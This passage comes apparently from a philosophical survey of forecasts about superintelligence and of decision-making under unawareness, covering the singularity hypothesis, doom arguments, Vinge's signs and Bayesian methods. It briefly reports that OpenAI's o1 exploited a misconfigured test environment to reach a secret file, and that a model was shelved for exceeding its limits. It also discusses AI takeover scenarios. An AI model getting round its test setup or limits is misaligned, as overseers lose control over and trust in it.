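His clearest example concerns ageing. We can legitimately say that if we could ever abolish ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Without that condition, the claim becomes that anyone who doubts research will achieve this soon is already an accomplice to murder. Suppose, with invented figures, that the treatment has a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2060 and a 40 per cent chance of causing a certain problem if it does. The chance of the problem is then 2 per cent, but a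 reader who has forgotten the condition will worry as if it were 40 per cent.

Nordmann also quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell by concentrating. Users had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or five letters, about four years later. According to the minutes, with "a similar rate of progress" they might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020. Ordinary speech runs at about 150 words a minute, or roughly 6,000 bits on the same scale. Neither reading of "a similar rate" gives 2020, since users would have reached that speed around 2012 with another twentyfold gain every four years, but would have needed another six centuries with the same number of extra bits each year.

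In 2023 two American teams reported decoding patients' attempts to speak at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of normal speech. So the workshop was too optimistic about the date but right that much faster devices were possible. Nordmann had doubted that such work was on a path towards communicating thoughts, and he listed the fear that machines would invade the privacy of our minds among his examples of "if and then". In 2025 Stanford researchers decoded some sentences that volunteers only imagined saying. They also tested a silent password that would keep the device from picking up private thoughts, a problem that had therefore been worth considering early.

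Nordmann is also a little unfair to Bostrom when he accuses him of treating AI as a serious prospect merely because nobody could prove it impossible. Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, so people should also consider the alternative. This doesn't treat a possibility as a fact. Nordmann is more convincing when he argues that physical possibility is not enough, since engineers can't build everything the laws of nature allow. He contrasts enhancement with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it, rather than calling for an ethics of life under water.

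Nordmann objects partly because he regards ethical concern as a scarce resource that people squander on incredible futures. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of our most important ethical projects. She considers speculation a red herring and thinks we should concentrate on whatever would do the most good, which may include preparing for an unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. In a 2007 book on nanoethics, the editors similarly thought that remote scenarios merit consideration if they would be very disruptive.

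Nordmann and Rip (2009) argue in *Mind the gap revisited* that speculation can draw ethicists away from other work. While ethicists discussed machines that read minds, few examined deep-brain stimulation, which helps patients with Parkinson's disease but can also alter moods and even personalities. Few asked how remote monitoring would change relations between patients and doctors. Nordmann and Rip accept that ethics has to use hypothetical cases, but they want promises about a technology to be checked for plausibility, and they complain that hardly any institution does this.

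Roache needs those checks too, because weighing a remote disaster against a present problem requires some idea of how likely the disaster is. An ethicist who takes that probability from the technology's promoters will get the comparison wrong. The remaining disagreement is about how much attention to give a possibility while its probability is unclear.

### Whether growth will continue

Thorstad applies this kind of check to the singularity hypothesis, which holds that Good's intelligence explosion will keep accelerating until humanity's fate depends on the machines. He is willing to grant that "general intelligence" makes sense and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the assumption about growth. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, a machine's intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

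A claim that passes all three tests is worth examining but may still be false. Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 forecast by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, who found that world population had followed a curve that would reach infinity in November 2026. The forecast passes the tests because it ruled out nearly every other outcome, gave its equation and could be proved wrong early. But population growth began to slow in the late 1960s, and by 2020 there were fewer than 8 billion people, far below the roughly 27 billion on the curve.

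Thorstad gives five reasons to expect growth in machine intelligence to slow. He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He then argues that good ideas become harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies put much more money and many more people into research as its productivity fell eighteenfold. He also expects physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the amount of heat a circuit can withstand.

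Another of his reasons concerns bottlenecks. If a process has a part p that we can speed up by a factor s, and a remainder that we can't, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If p is nine-tenths, making that part a thousand times faster makes the whole process less than ten times faster. Something similar may be happening in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. The formula gives those figures if writing code accounts for a little over a third of the work of releasing a program.

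The last reason is that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in areas like chess ratings and weather forecasts. Thorstad invited defenders to find a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially, and wrote that nobody had. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has since offered a candidate, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a given system completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and later corrections, this rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to roughly three hours for GPT-5 in 2025. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months, which would mean a thousandfold increase in a little over three years.

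This weakens Thorstad's fifth reason, but much of his case still holds. Task length isn't the same as intelligence, and developers were buying much more computing power over the same period. Steady doubling is also slower than the growth in Bostrom's model. Most importantly, Thorstad argues that growth has to continue through many further doublings, and a good fit to the last few years can't establish that it will.

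Thorstad raises the same objection against the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing, who differed only slightly from an average person in design ability, helped produce the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one early data point, from before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

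In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author answer Thorstad and other sceptics. They separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak one is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. They also model the conditions under which growth would be fast. A simplified model of this type shows why harder ideas needn't stop an explosion. Let A be the quality of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do the research on improving it:

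growth rate of A = k · A^(γ − β)

Here k is a constant, γ (gamma) sets how much research effort grows as the software improves, and β (beta) sets how much harder each further improvement becomes. Suppose A has quadrupled and γ is 1, so four times as much research is going on. Ideas get harder to find whether β is 0.5 or 1.5. If β is 0.5, improvements have become twice as hard and growth is twice as fast as before. If β is 1.5, they have become eight times as hard and growth is half as fast.

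Readers of *Rebooting the singularity* questioned the assumption that γ is 1. One doubted that running a second copy of a system is like hiring a second researcher, who brings different training and ideas. An author replied that if a machine could duplicate Ava, a talented engineer, the copies could retrain and branch out, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker people. The reader agreed about the first few copies but thought that a firm staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" where everyone had her blind spots.

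Another exchange was about an estimate from linear programming, a family of mathematical methods for finding the best plan under constraints. With γ at 1, growth accelerates if 1/β is greater than 1. The reader found a slipped decimal point in the authors' range for 1/β, which should have run from 0.82 to 2.42. Because that range contains 1, it is consistent with both an explosion and a slowdown. Still, the two sides now disagree about measurable quantities, so the hypothesis does well on the second test and fairly well on the third.

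### An outcome without a path

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with something like present techniques and understanding would kill everyone. They don't claim to know how it would do so, and they offer the book's story about a machine called Sable as one way things might go. They compare the situation to a game against a far stronger chess program, the standard case of Vingean uncertainty.

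Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, replied later that year in an essay called *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*. They have a financial interest, but they are not sceptics about fast progress. Erdil and Besiroglu had argued in 2023 that AI might bring explosive economic growth even if ideas get harder to find. They call the story of doom unfalsifiable because, they argue, no observation before the predicted catastrophe could count against it. Believers can take an AI system's cheating or lying as an early sign of danger, and can explain good behaviour by saying that the system is still too weak to do otherwise or is hiding its aims.

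The charge that the thesis is unfalsifiable is too strong if taken literally, because the thesis would be false if somebody built a superintelligence with present methods and people flourished alongside it for a century. Yudkowsky and Soares also state assumptions behind it, chiefly that present training methods can't reliably give a machine the aims its makers intend, and that a superintelligence would win a conflict with us. The charge is stronger on the third test, because if the decisive observation is everyone's death, we need evidence we can check before then.

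How much the good behaviour of today's AI systems should reassure us depends on how likely it would be if superintelligence were going to kill us, and how likely if it were not. Suppose, with invented figures, that the systems would have an 80 per cent chance of behaving well in the first case and a 95 per cent chance in the second. Someone who thought disaster 50 per cent likely should lower her estimate to about 46 per cent after seeing them behave well, so the observation is only weak evidence against the thesis. People who disagree about the book could make progress by committing to such figures before the next systems appear.

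Yudkowsky answered a similar charge in a 2024 dialogue, *"Empiricism!" as Anti-Epistemology*. In it, the promoter of a fraudulent investment scheme boasts that every investor so far has received the promised return, and accuses doubters of preferring theory to evidence. A scheme that pays old investors with new investors' money looks sound until it collapses, so the payments are weak evidence that it is sound. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a run of well-behaved AI systems as proof of safety. But an auditor can establish today that the scheme has no real investments. Yudkowsky and Soares need comparable evidence, a fault that people can examine in present systems and that would become fatal in much more capable ones.

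People who expect a superintelligence to be fatal to us do have some evidence from existing systems. In a security test in 2024, an OpenAI model called o1 found that the server it was supposed to break into was not running, and it used a misconfigured part of the test environment to get the secret file anyway. This suggests that training can produce systems that persist in pursuing a goal by routes nobody planned. It is weaker evidence that a later system would have a goal that was fatal to us. People who expect a superintelligence to be safe also have to argue from systems that are not superintelligent.

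### Vinge's dates and warning signs

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates to avoid a deadline that kept moving, after mentioning a complaint that AI enthusiasts had spent the last thirty years promising success within thirty years. He was right about the first date. As of late 2026 no system greatly outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, so the second remains open for another four years. He gave no probability, so we can't score him as strictly as a forecaster who had said "80 per cent".

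He also thought that if the singularity was not coming, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further progress required. Processor clock speeds did stop rising much at about that time, but the number of transistors in the best circuits kept growing and, by Thorstad's figures, reached 114 billion in 2022.

In the 1998 debate, Vinge proposed another possible barrier, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the rule of thumb that transistor counts double about every two years. Vinge's principle, which he did not claim was true, is that software improves only in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each thousandfold improvement in hardware would then improve software by only the same fixed amount. The principle is very close to Thorstad's fifth reason. Vinge expected large software projects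 to keep failing if it held, and he named signs that would count against it.

One was a change in how people build large systems. If programmers kept writing deterministic instructions, Vinge would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to biological methods for their most powerful machines, he thought the singularity was probably coming, and that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe such systems in animal terms. This has largely happened, though somewhat later than he suggested. Developers train large neural networks and then study what forms inside them. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic titled a paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

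Vinge also expected biological methods to be more reliable for very large systems, including those on which lives depend. So far they have not been. According to Reuters in September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it did not reliably stay within its given limits in internal tests. AI systems also write much ordinary deterministic code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, writes more than 80 per cent of the company's new code.

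The next sign was that the most effective research groups would no longer be severely short of scientists and engineers. The companies report rapid change. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

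Other evidence is less impressive. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which suggests that companies could not easily do without such workers. The shortage may be easing for routine work, but Vinge's sign has not yet appeared.

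The remaining sign was "true, persistent technological unemployment", which Vinge distinguished from jobs moving between sectors. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated a Stanford study of American employment and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement. The gap could be an early stage of the unemployment Vinge described, or it could close as young people choose other careers, which would be the movement between sectors that he excluded.

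One of the three signs has largely appeared, one is doubtful and one is absent. The one that appeared, neural networks taking over from handwritten rules, may also be the least informative, because it could have happened even if progress later stalled. It is harder to imagine progress stalling in a world with no need for more researchers.

### The record of long-range forecasts

How much to trust any of these forecasts depends partly on how accurate similar ones have been. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser found very little evidence on this. Past forecasts were often too vague to be judged right or wrong, and few included probabilities.

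In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel of experts had judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications to have come true in time, but fewer than half of those in the other fields. Kahn and Wiener did well where a steady trend in the cost and power of hardware continued for three decades.

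Forecasts of AI itself have a worse record. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like both amateurs' predictions and those that had already failed. For this reason, a reader in 1993 would have been right to discount Vinge's dates.

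Sceptics have also been wrong. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records on other questions gave AI an average chance of 2.3 per cent of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists in the subject gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. A common way to score a probability p is the Brier score, (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The two groups' averages score 0.95 and 0.84, while a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. One question proves little about anyone's skill, but this forecast looked only three years ahead.

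To measure experts' accuracy, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. Most of the questions were about events no more than a few years away. As a group, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

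Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later tested forecasts over periods of up to 25 years, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). They compared how well specialists and well-informed generalists predicted two things that seldom change, which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders run. Accuracy declined gradually as the periods grew longer. The specialists did better than the generalists on nuclear weapons, but not on borders.

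These results suggest that people can foresee some things a generation ahead, but they give less support to forecasts about superintelligence. Tetlock and colleagues chose questions about things that change slowly, and a forecaster can do well on those by expecting most countries to stay as they are. If Good was right about an intelligence explosion, many things that used to change slowly would start to change fast, and a record of forecasting slow changes would be a poor guide to them.

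## Acting on possibilities nobody can describe

Someone who distrusts every forecast about superintelligence still has to decide whether to fund it, regulate it or leave it alone. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that, on the strong reading, she has no reason to try to make the world after the singularity go well, because she can't anticipate how her actions will affect it.

We can't refute the strong reading by claiming that we have reasons to try. We have such reasons only if we can foresee something about the effects of what we do, which is the point in dispute. A believer in the strong reading will therefore deny that we have them.

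Bostrom's point works better against people who hold the strong reading and also campaign for a faster or slower arrival. They have to base their case entirely on what happens beforehand, such as cures for diseases or job losses.

He also moves quickly from saying we have no knowledge to saying we have no reasons to act. People who buy fire insurance don't know whether their house will burn down, but they have a rough idea of how likely a fire is and how bad it would be. If we could make similarly rough estimates about outcomes we can't describe, we could still have reasons to act on them.

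### Something not on the list

The standard theory of decision starts from a list. The decision-maker writes down every relevant way the world might be, gives each a probability p, and gives each result of an action a number u for how much she wants it. She then chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

EU = Σ p · u

Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* gives the example of an Australian conservationist in the 1920s deciding whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She lists two possibilities, that the moth will eat the cactus and that it won't. Suppose, with invented figures, that success is worth 100, failure is worth −10, doing nothing is worth 0, and the chance of success is 30 per cent. Releasing the moth then has an expected utility of 30 − 7 = 23, which is more than doing nothing, so she should release it.

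Her list leaves out the possibility that the moth will eat native plants and become a pest itself. Philosophers and economists call her condition unawareness, which means that a decision-maker has not thought of, or cannot describe, some possible outcomes. The real moth destroyed the cactus and did little harm. But the cane toad, which Australians released in 1935 to control beetles, poisoned many of the native animals that tried to eat it.

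An obvious remedy is to add a line to the list for everything else. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* follows the philosopher Abner Shimony in defining this "catchall hypothesis" as the hypothesis that all available theories are false. The American statistician L. J. Savage defended the remedy in a discussion published in 1962 and reproduced in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2014). He admitted that lists of hypotheses are often incomplete. Someone who asks for the melting point of californium, for example, has overlooked the possibility that it turns straight from solid to gas. But he thought one could always complete the list by "tacking on a catch-all 'something else'".

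The British statistician George Barnard asked him what the probability is that a penny comes up heads, given the hypothesis "something else". Nobody can say, and this makes it hard to weigh evidence against the catch-all. Suppose a doctor gives each of two diseases, A and B, a 45 per cent chance, and gives "something else" the remaining 10 per cent. A blood test then shows a result that one in five patients with A would have and one in twenty patients with B. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of A is now

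(0.45 × 0.2) / (0.45 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.1 × c)

where c is the chance of that result given "something else". If c is 0, the probability of A is 80 per cent. If c is 1, it is only 42 per cent, and "something else" has risen from 10 per cent to 47. The doctor knows that A is four times as likely as B whatever c is, but she doesn't know whether A is likely.

Dennis Lindley, another statistician in the discussion, saw no difficulty, since one can report the probabilities on the condition that the truth is on the list. Egon Pearson suggested that people start out knowing that their answer is conditional, "and when you come to the answer you forget about it." I. J. Good, who published his idea of an intelligence explosion a few years later, proposed a conditional bet, which is cancelled if the condition fails. That is a sound way to gamble, but if a superintelligence turns out to be of a kind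 that wasn't on the list, nobody can cancel its arrival.

Savage thought his remedy was workable only if you can honestly believe that "something else" is rather improbable. You usually can when forecasting next week's weather. But an honest forecaster of a world full of minds far better than ours might have to give "something else" most of the probability, and she would then learn very little from the method.

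### Counting what has turned up only once

In some cases there is evidence about how likely something new is. Good and Alan Turing developed a method for this while breaking German codes during the Second World War. Suppose a naturalist catches 200 moths in a wood, and 14 of them belong to species that she has caught only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that her next moth belongs to a new species is

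(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations) = 14/200 = 7 per cent

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains why this works. If we set aside each moth in turn and look for its species among the other 199, the species is missing only when the naturalist caught it once, which happened for 14 of the 200 moths. So a moth added to a sample of 199 would have been new about 7 per cent of the time, and the chance is nearly the same for a moth added to the full 200. The naturalist can estimate this without knowing what the missing species look like, or even how many there are.

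An older rule uses less of the evidence. The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed it in 1838, as Zabell recounts in *Predicting the Unpredictable*. If t kinds were known before sampling began and there have been N observations, the chance that the next is of a new kind is 1/(N + t + 1). For a naturalist who knew no species at the start and has observed 200 moths, the chance is 1/201, or about half a per cent, whether the moths belong to three species or to ninety. One can, however, adjust the rule by giving novelty a larger weight at the start.

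Both rules assume that the future is sampled like the past. Hsu's derivation requires every observation to be an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. Zabell's justification of De Morgan's rule requires that the order of the observations not affect their probability. If the naturalist's moths were all familiar until last Tuesday and have all been unfamiliar since, the order is the most important thing she has learned, and a rule that ignores it will mislead her.

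Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody will move her trap to another continent tonight, where every moth would be new to her. The chance that her next moth is new is then 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 100, or about 35 per cent. She could not have learned about the 30 per cent from her sample of 200. The arrival of superintelligence would be a move of this sort, so we can't use a count of past surprises to predict how many will follow it. Even without a move, Good and Toulmin found in *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage* that their unmodified estimate of what a further sample will contain is generally useless when that sample is more than twice the size of the original.

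The naturalist's 7 per cent also doesn't measure the chance that the new moth will eat her cabbages. To decide what to do, she needs to know how bad the unknown might be as well as how likely it is.

### When a new possibility turns up

Ordinary Bayesian learning removes possibilities from a list and shares out their probability among those that remain. *Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø (2010), describes what happens when the list gets longer. Each possibility on their list, called a "state", matches each action with the consequence it would have, so two actions and two consequences give four states. If someone discovers a third consequence, there are nine.

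One of their examples is Columbus, who presumably considered that he might reach India, turn back or sink, but not that he might find a continent unknown to him. Suppose he becomes aware of this last possibility before he sails and gives it a 40 per cent chance. Karni and Vierø's rule is that the old possibilities must give up probability in proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same:

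| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches India | 50% | 30% |
| Turns back | 30% | 18% |
| Sinks | 20% | 12% |
| Finds an unknown continent | Not considered | 40% |

He still thinks reaching India is two and a half times as likely as sinking. If he later rules out the new continent, ordinary Bayesian learning returns his probabilities to 50, 30 and 20 per cent, which is why the rule has its name. The rule doesn't specify how he should arrive at the 40 per cent.

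The rule is attractive because it would let us trust some of our present opinions however strange the future proves to be. We could be wrong about how likely everything on our list is and still be right about which items are likelier than others. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that we can't count on this. They imagine that your partner tells you she has to work late, and you then see her go into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are probably having an affair rather than just being good friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, a possibility you had not considered. You might now reverse the odds, from four to one in favour of an affair to four to one against. This seems perfectly reasonable, but the rule forbids it.

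The rule fails here because the new idea doesn't exclude every possibility on the old list. Good friends plan parties, so the idea supports one old possibility over another. For Columbus, finding a continent excluded all the other outcomes, and Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be right in such cases. But science often works like the surprise party. When Einstein proposed special relativity, physicists became more confident that all observers measure the same speed of light, relative to the older hypothesis that the measured speed depends on the observer's motion.

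A defender of the rule can say that in these examples you first become aware of the party, which leaves the old ratios unchanged, and then learn something from it, which changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step is odd and unmotivated, since no new evidence has arrived after your friend's remark. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also divides the process in two, but he thinks we first need an account of how a person's picture of the possibilities changes, and can only then ask how her old probabilities carry over to the new picture.

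Whoever is right about the formal rule, an idea that posthumans have and we lack could change what we ought to think about possibilities we have already listed, including their relative likelihood. So we can't assume that only the possibilities missing from our list are in doubt.

### Planning for what may be missing

Someone may suspect that she has overlooked a possibility even if she can't describe it. In their book, Steele and Stefánsson compare her to a driver who can't see the potholes in the road but can slow down where the road looks bad. They suggest treating a situation's newness and complexity as warning signs, and they expect people to learn from experience which situations have surprised them.

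They doubt that anyone can reason about a catch-all containing every possibility she has missed, because that would be the set of all possibilities minus those on her list, and she has no grasp of the full set. They instead use a "subjective catch-all", which stands only for what she suspects may be missing. Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried this on anything like the necessary scale, and even people who study it admit that most of its side effects are unknown.

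Suppose, again with invented figures, that a policy-maker values the plan at 10 on average across all the outcomes she can describe, and values doing nothing at 0. She gives her catch-all a 10 per cent chance. The plan's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × u, where u is the value she places on the unknown outcomes, so it is negative if u is below −90. If she turns the plan down, we can infer that she values the unknown outcomes at −90 or lower, compared with what might happen otherwise. Her caution is then consistent with maximising expected utility, even if every outcome she can describe favours the plan.

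This explains her decision without justifying it. If she had approved the plan, we would have inferred by the same method that she values the unknown more highly. Doing nothing has a catch-all too, since a planet that goes on warming may also produce unforeseen effects. A policy-maker who fears only the unknown results of acting has not treated her options equally. Karni and Vierø (2016) go further and show how to assign a utility to consequences that are unimaginable and may not exist. They too derive the number from a person's choices, so it reflects that person's attitude to the unknown and is not evidence about what the unknown contains.

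Steele and Stefánsson propose one constraint on such attitudes. If you can say how confident you might be after your awareness has grown, your confidence today should be the average of those future levels, weighted by how likely you think each is. Someone who thinks she is equally likely to end up 20 per cent or 60 per cent confident that a technology is safe should be 40 per cent confident now. She would be inconsistent if she felt calm today but expected her discoveries, on balance, to alarm her.

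The constraint applies only to people who expect to remain the same sort of thinker. If you expect to take a drug that will make you trust everybody, you shouldn't start trusting everybody now. A person who expects to become posthuman may therefore be unable to use the constraint, because she can't tell whether her later confidence will come from knowing more or only from having changed.

### Outcomes nobody has lived through

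The American philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that we can be unable to value an outcome even when we have listed it as a possibility. She imagines that you could become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say they love it, but they can't make you understand why. According to Paul, you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, so you can't work out how much you would enjoy it. Becoming one would also change what you enjoy. She thinks the same is true of having a first child. If you choose by comparing what each life would be like for you, you can't assign a value to one of them.

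Many critics reply that other people's reports can supply the missing information. Someone who has never had a child can ask parents, or read surveys of how satisfied they are, and estimate how she would probably find it. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, suggests treating the value of the experience as uncertain. If she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that parenthood would be worth 50 to her and a 30 per cent chance that it would be worth −20, its expected value is 29, and she can compare this with staying childless. Steele and Stefánsson, in a note on Paul, similarly argue that a person can judge whether an option is worth choosing without fully knowing what it is like. They point out that people go to film festivals partly to discover kinds of film they have never heard of.

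Paul can answer that the reports describe other people, and that the experience changed the people giving them. The vampires might be enthusiastic only because becoming a vampire makes people enthusiastic about it. This worry is legitimate for any experience that changes the person judging it, but it is weaker for parenthood, since parents disagree about it and some regret it.

Other critics appeal to higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want. Even if you don't know what it is like to be a vampire, you may know that you don't want to become someone who enjoys drinking blood. Paul's own, related proposal is that you choose based on whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become, rather than on how pleasant you expect it to be.

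When nobody has lived through an outcome, nobody can report on it, and Pettigrew's probabilities lose their best source of evidence. The first people to alter their minds radically could report to those who come after them, which is a reason to begin with a few volunteers and with changes that doctors can undo. Those reports would be open to the same suspicion as the vampires' and might also be hard to interpret, as Davidson warned about the Saturnian who claimed to be translating.

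Higher-order preferences can guide choices in more cases, because they depend on a description of the change, not a memory of it. I can want my descendants not to become indifferent to one another's pain, even if nobody has ever met such a being. But if humans have no concept for the most important change, I can't want it or want to avoid it under any description that would help me choose. Paul's proposal still works, because wanting to find out doesn't require knowing what one will find. It suits a volunteer better than a government, which would be changing everyone else's lives to satisfy some people's curiosity.

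Paul's problem does not apply to one important outcome, human extinction. Nobody has lived through it and nobody will, but we can value it without knowing what it would be like, because we already know what the things it would take away are like.

### Whether a best guess is always available

In 2000 the British philosopher James Lenman argued that we know very little about the results of nearly everything we do. He imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Small acts change who meets whom and which children are born, so most of their effects lie too far in the future for anyone to foresee. Lenman concluded that we can't be required to choose whatever has the best consequences overall, since we have almost no idea what that is. Philosophers call this condition cluelessness,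 and it exists with or without a singularity.

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves answered part of this in 2016. If you help an old woman across the road, you may delay a driver and so cause the birth of a future tyrant, but you are just as likely to prevent one. You can therefore treat the two possibilities as cancelling out and decide based on how helping would affect the woman. Greaves thought other cases were harder. Giving people nets against malaria saves children, but it may also change how fast a population grows. That could strain resources or speed up invention, which could in turn affect how long humanity lasts. There are reasons on both sides and no agreed way of weighing them, so we can't assume that they balance.

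One response is to represent such a state of mind by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Someone might put the chance that a pause in AI development would make catastrophe less likely at between 40 and 70 per cent, and decline to narrow it further. Under a common decision rule, one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the set. If a pause would do 10 units of good when it helps and 10 of harm when it backfires, its expected value runs from −2 to 4, so the rule does not favour either pausing or not pausing.

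Anthony DiGiovanni defended this approach in a series of posts in 2025. He distinguishes suspending judgment from thinking the two sides equally likely. Suppose a petition for a pause has 34,000 signatures and then gets 6,000 more. If you had thought help and harm exactly equally likely, this slight new evidence should tip you in favour, so if you are still undecided, you were suspending judgment. The range in the figures above might move to between 41 and 71 per cent, which still includes 50. He also argued that unawareness makes the problem much worse for people who want to do the most good over the whole future, because they have to put a value on broad descriptions of outcomes whose contents they can't list.

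Defenders of best guesses reply that everyone has to act, and that acting implicitly commits you to some probability. They also point out that good forecasters do better than chance when they assign exact probabilities to unclear political questions. DiGiovanni answers that when the long-run effects don't settle which of two options to choose, you can choose for other reasons, such as a duty to stop an ongoing atrocity, so your choice needn't reveal a hidden probability. He also doubts that we can tell how far the forecasters' skill extends to the distant future.

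Anybody can name a number as a best guess, but reasonable methods of finding one can disagree. Suppose a disaster requires two things to happen, that the chance of the first is between 20 and 80 per cent, and that the chance of the second, given the first, is in the same range. The chance of the disaster is then between 4 and 64 per cent, and the middle of that range is 34. But if you take the middle of each range before multiplying, you get 25. A person who would take precautions against any risk above 2 per cent can ignore the difference, since the whole range is above 2. If she would act only above 30 per cent, her decision depends on an arbitrary choice of method, and it would be more honest to say that her evidence doesn't settle the matter. The ends of her range may be arbitrary too, as DiGiovanni concedes, but if she keeps the whole range, she is less likely to mistake a product of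 her method for something her evidence shows.

Critics find it absurd that a theory of choice should permit almost anything. DiGiovanni replies that it does so only for people with very ambitious aims. Nobody needs to suspend judgment about whether to walk blindfolded into traffic, because on any reasonable estimate of the probabilities it is more dangerous than staying on the pavement. A mother who wants her children to be alive in 2060 can compare some AI policies in the same way, even if she is unsure of much else. Someone who wants the greatest total happiness over all future time may be unable to rank those policies, because that total depends on what posthumans are like and how many there will be.
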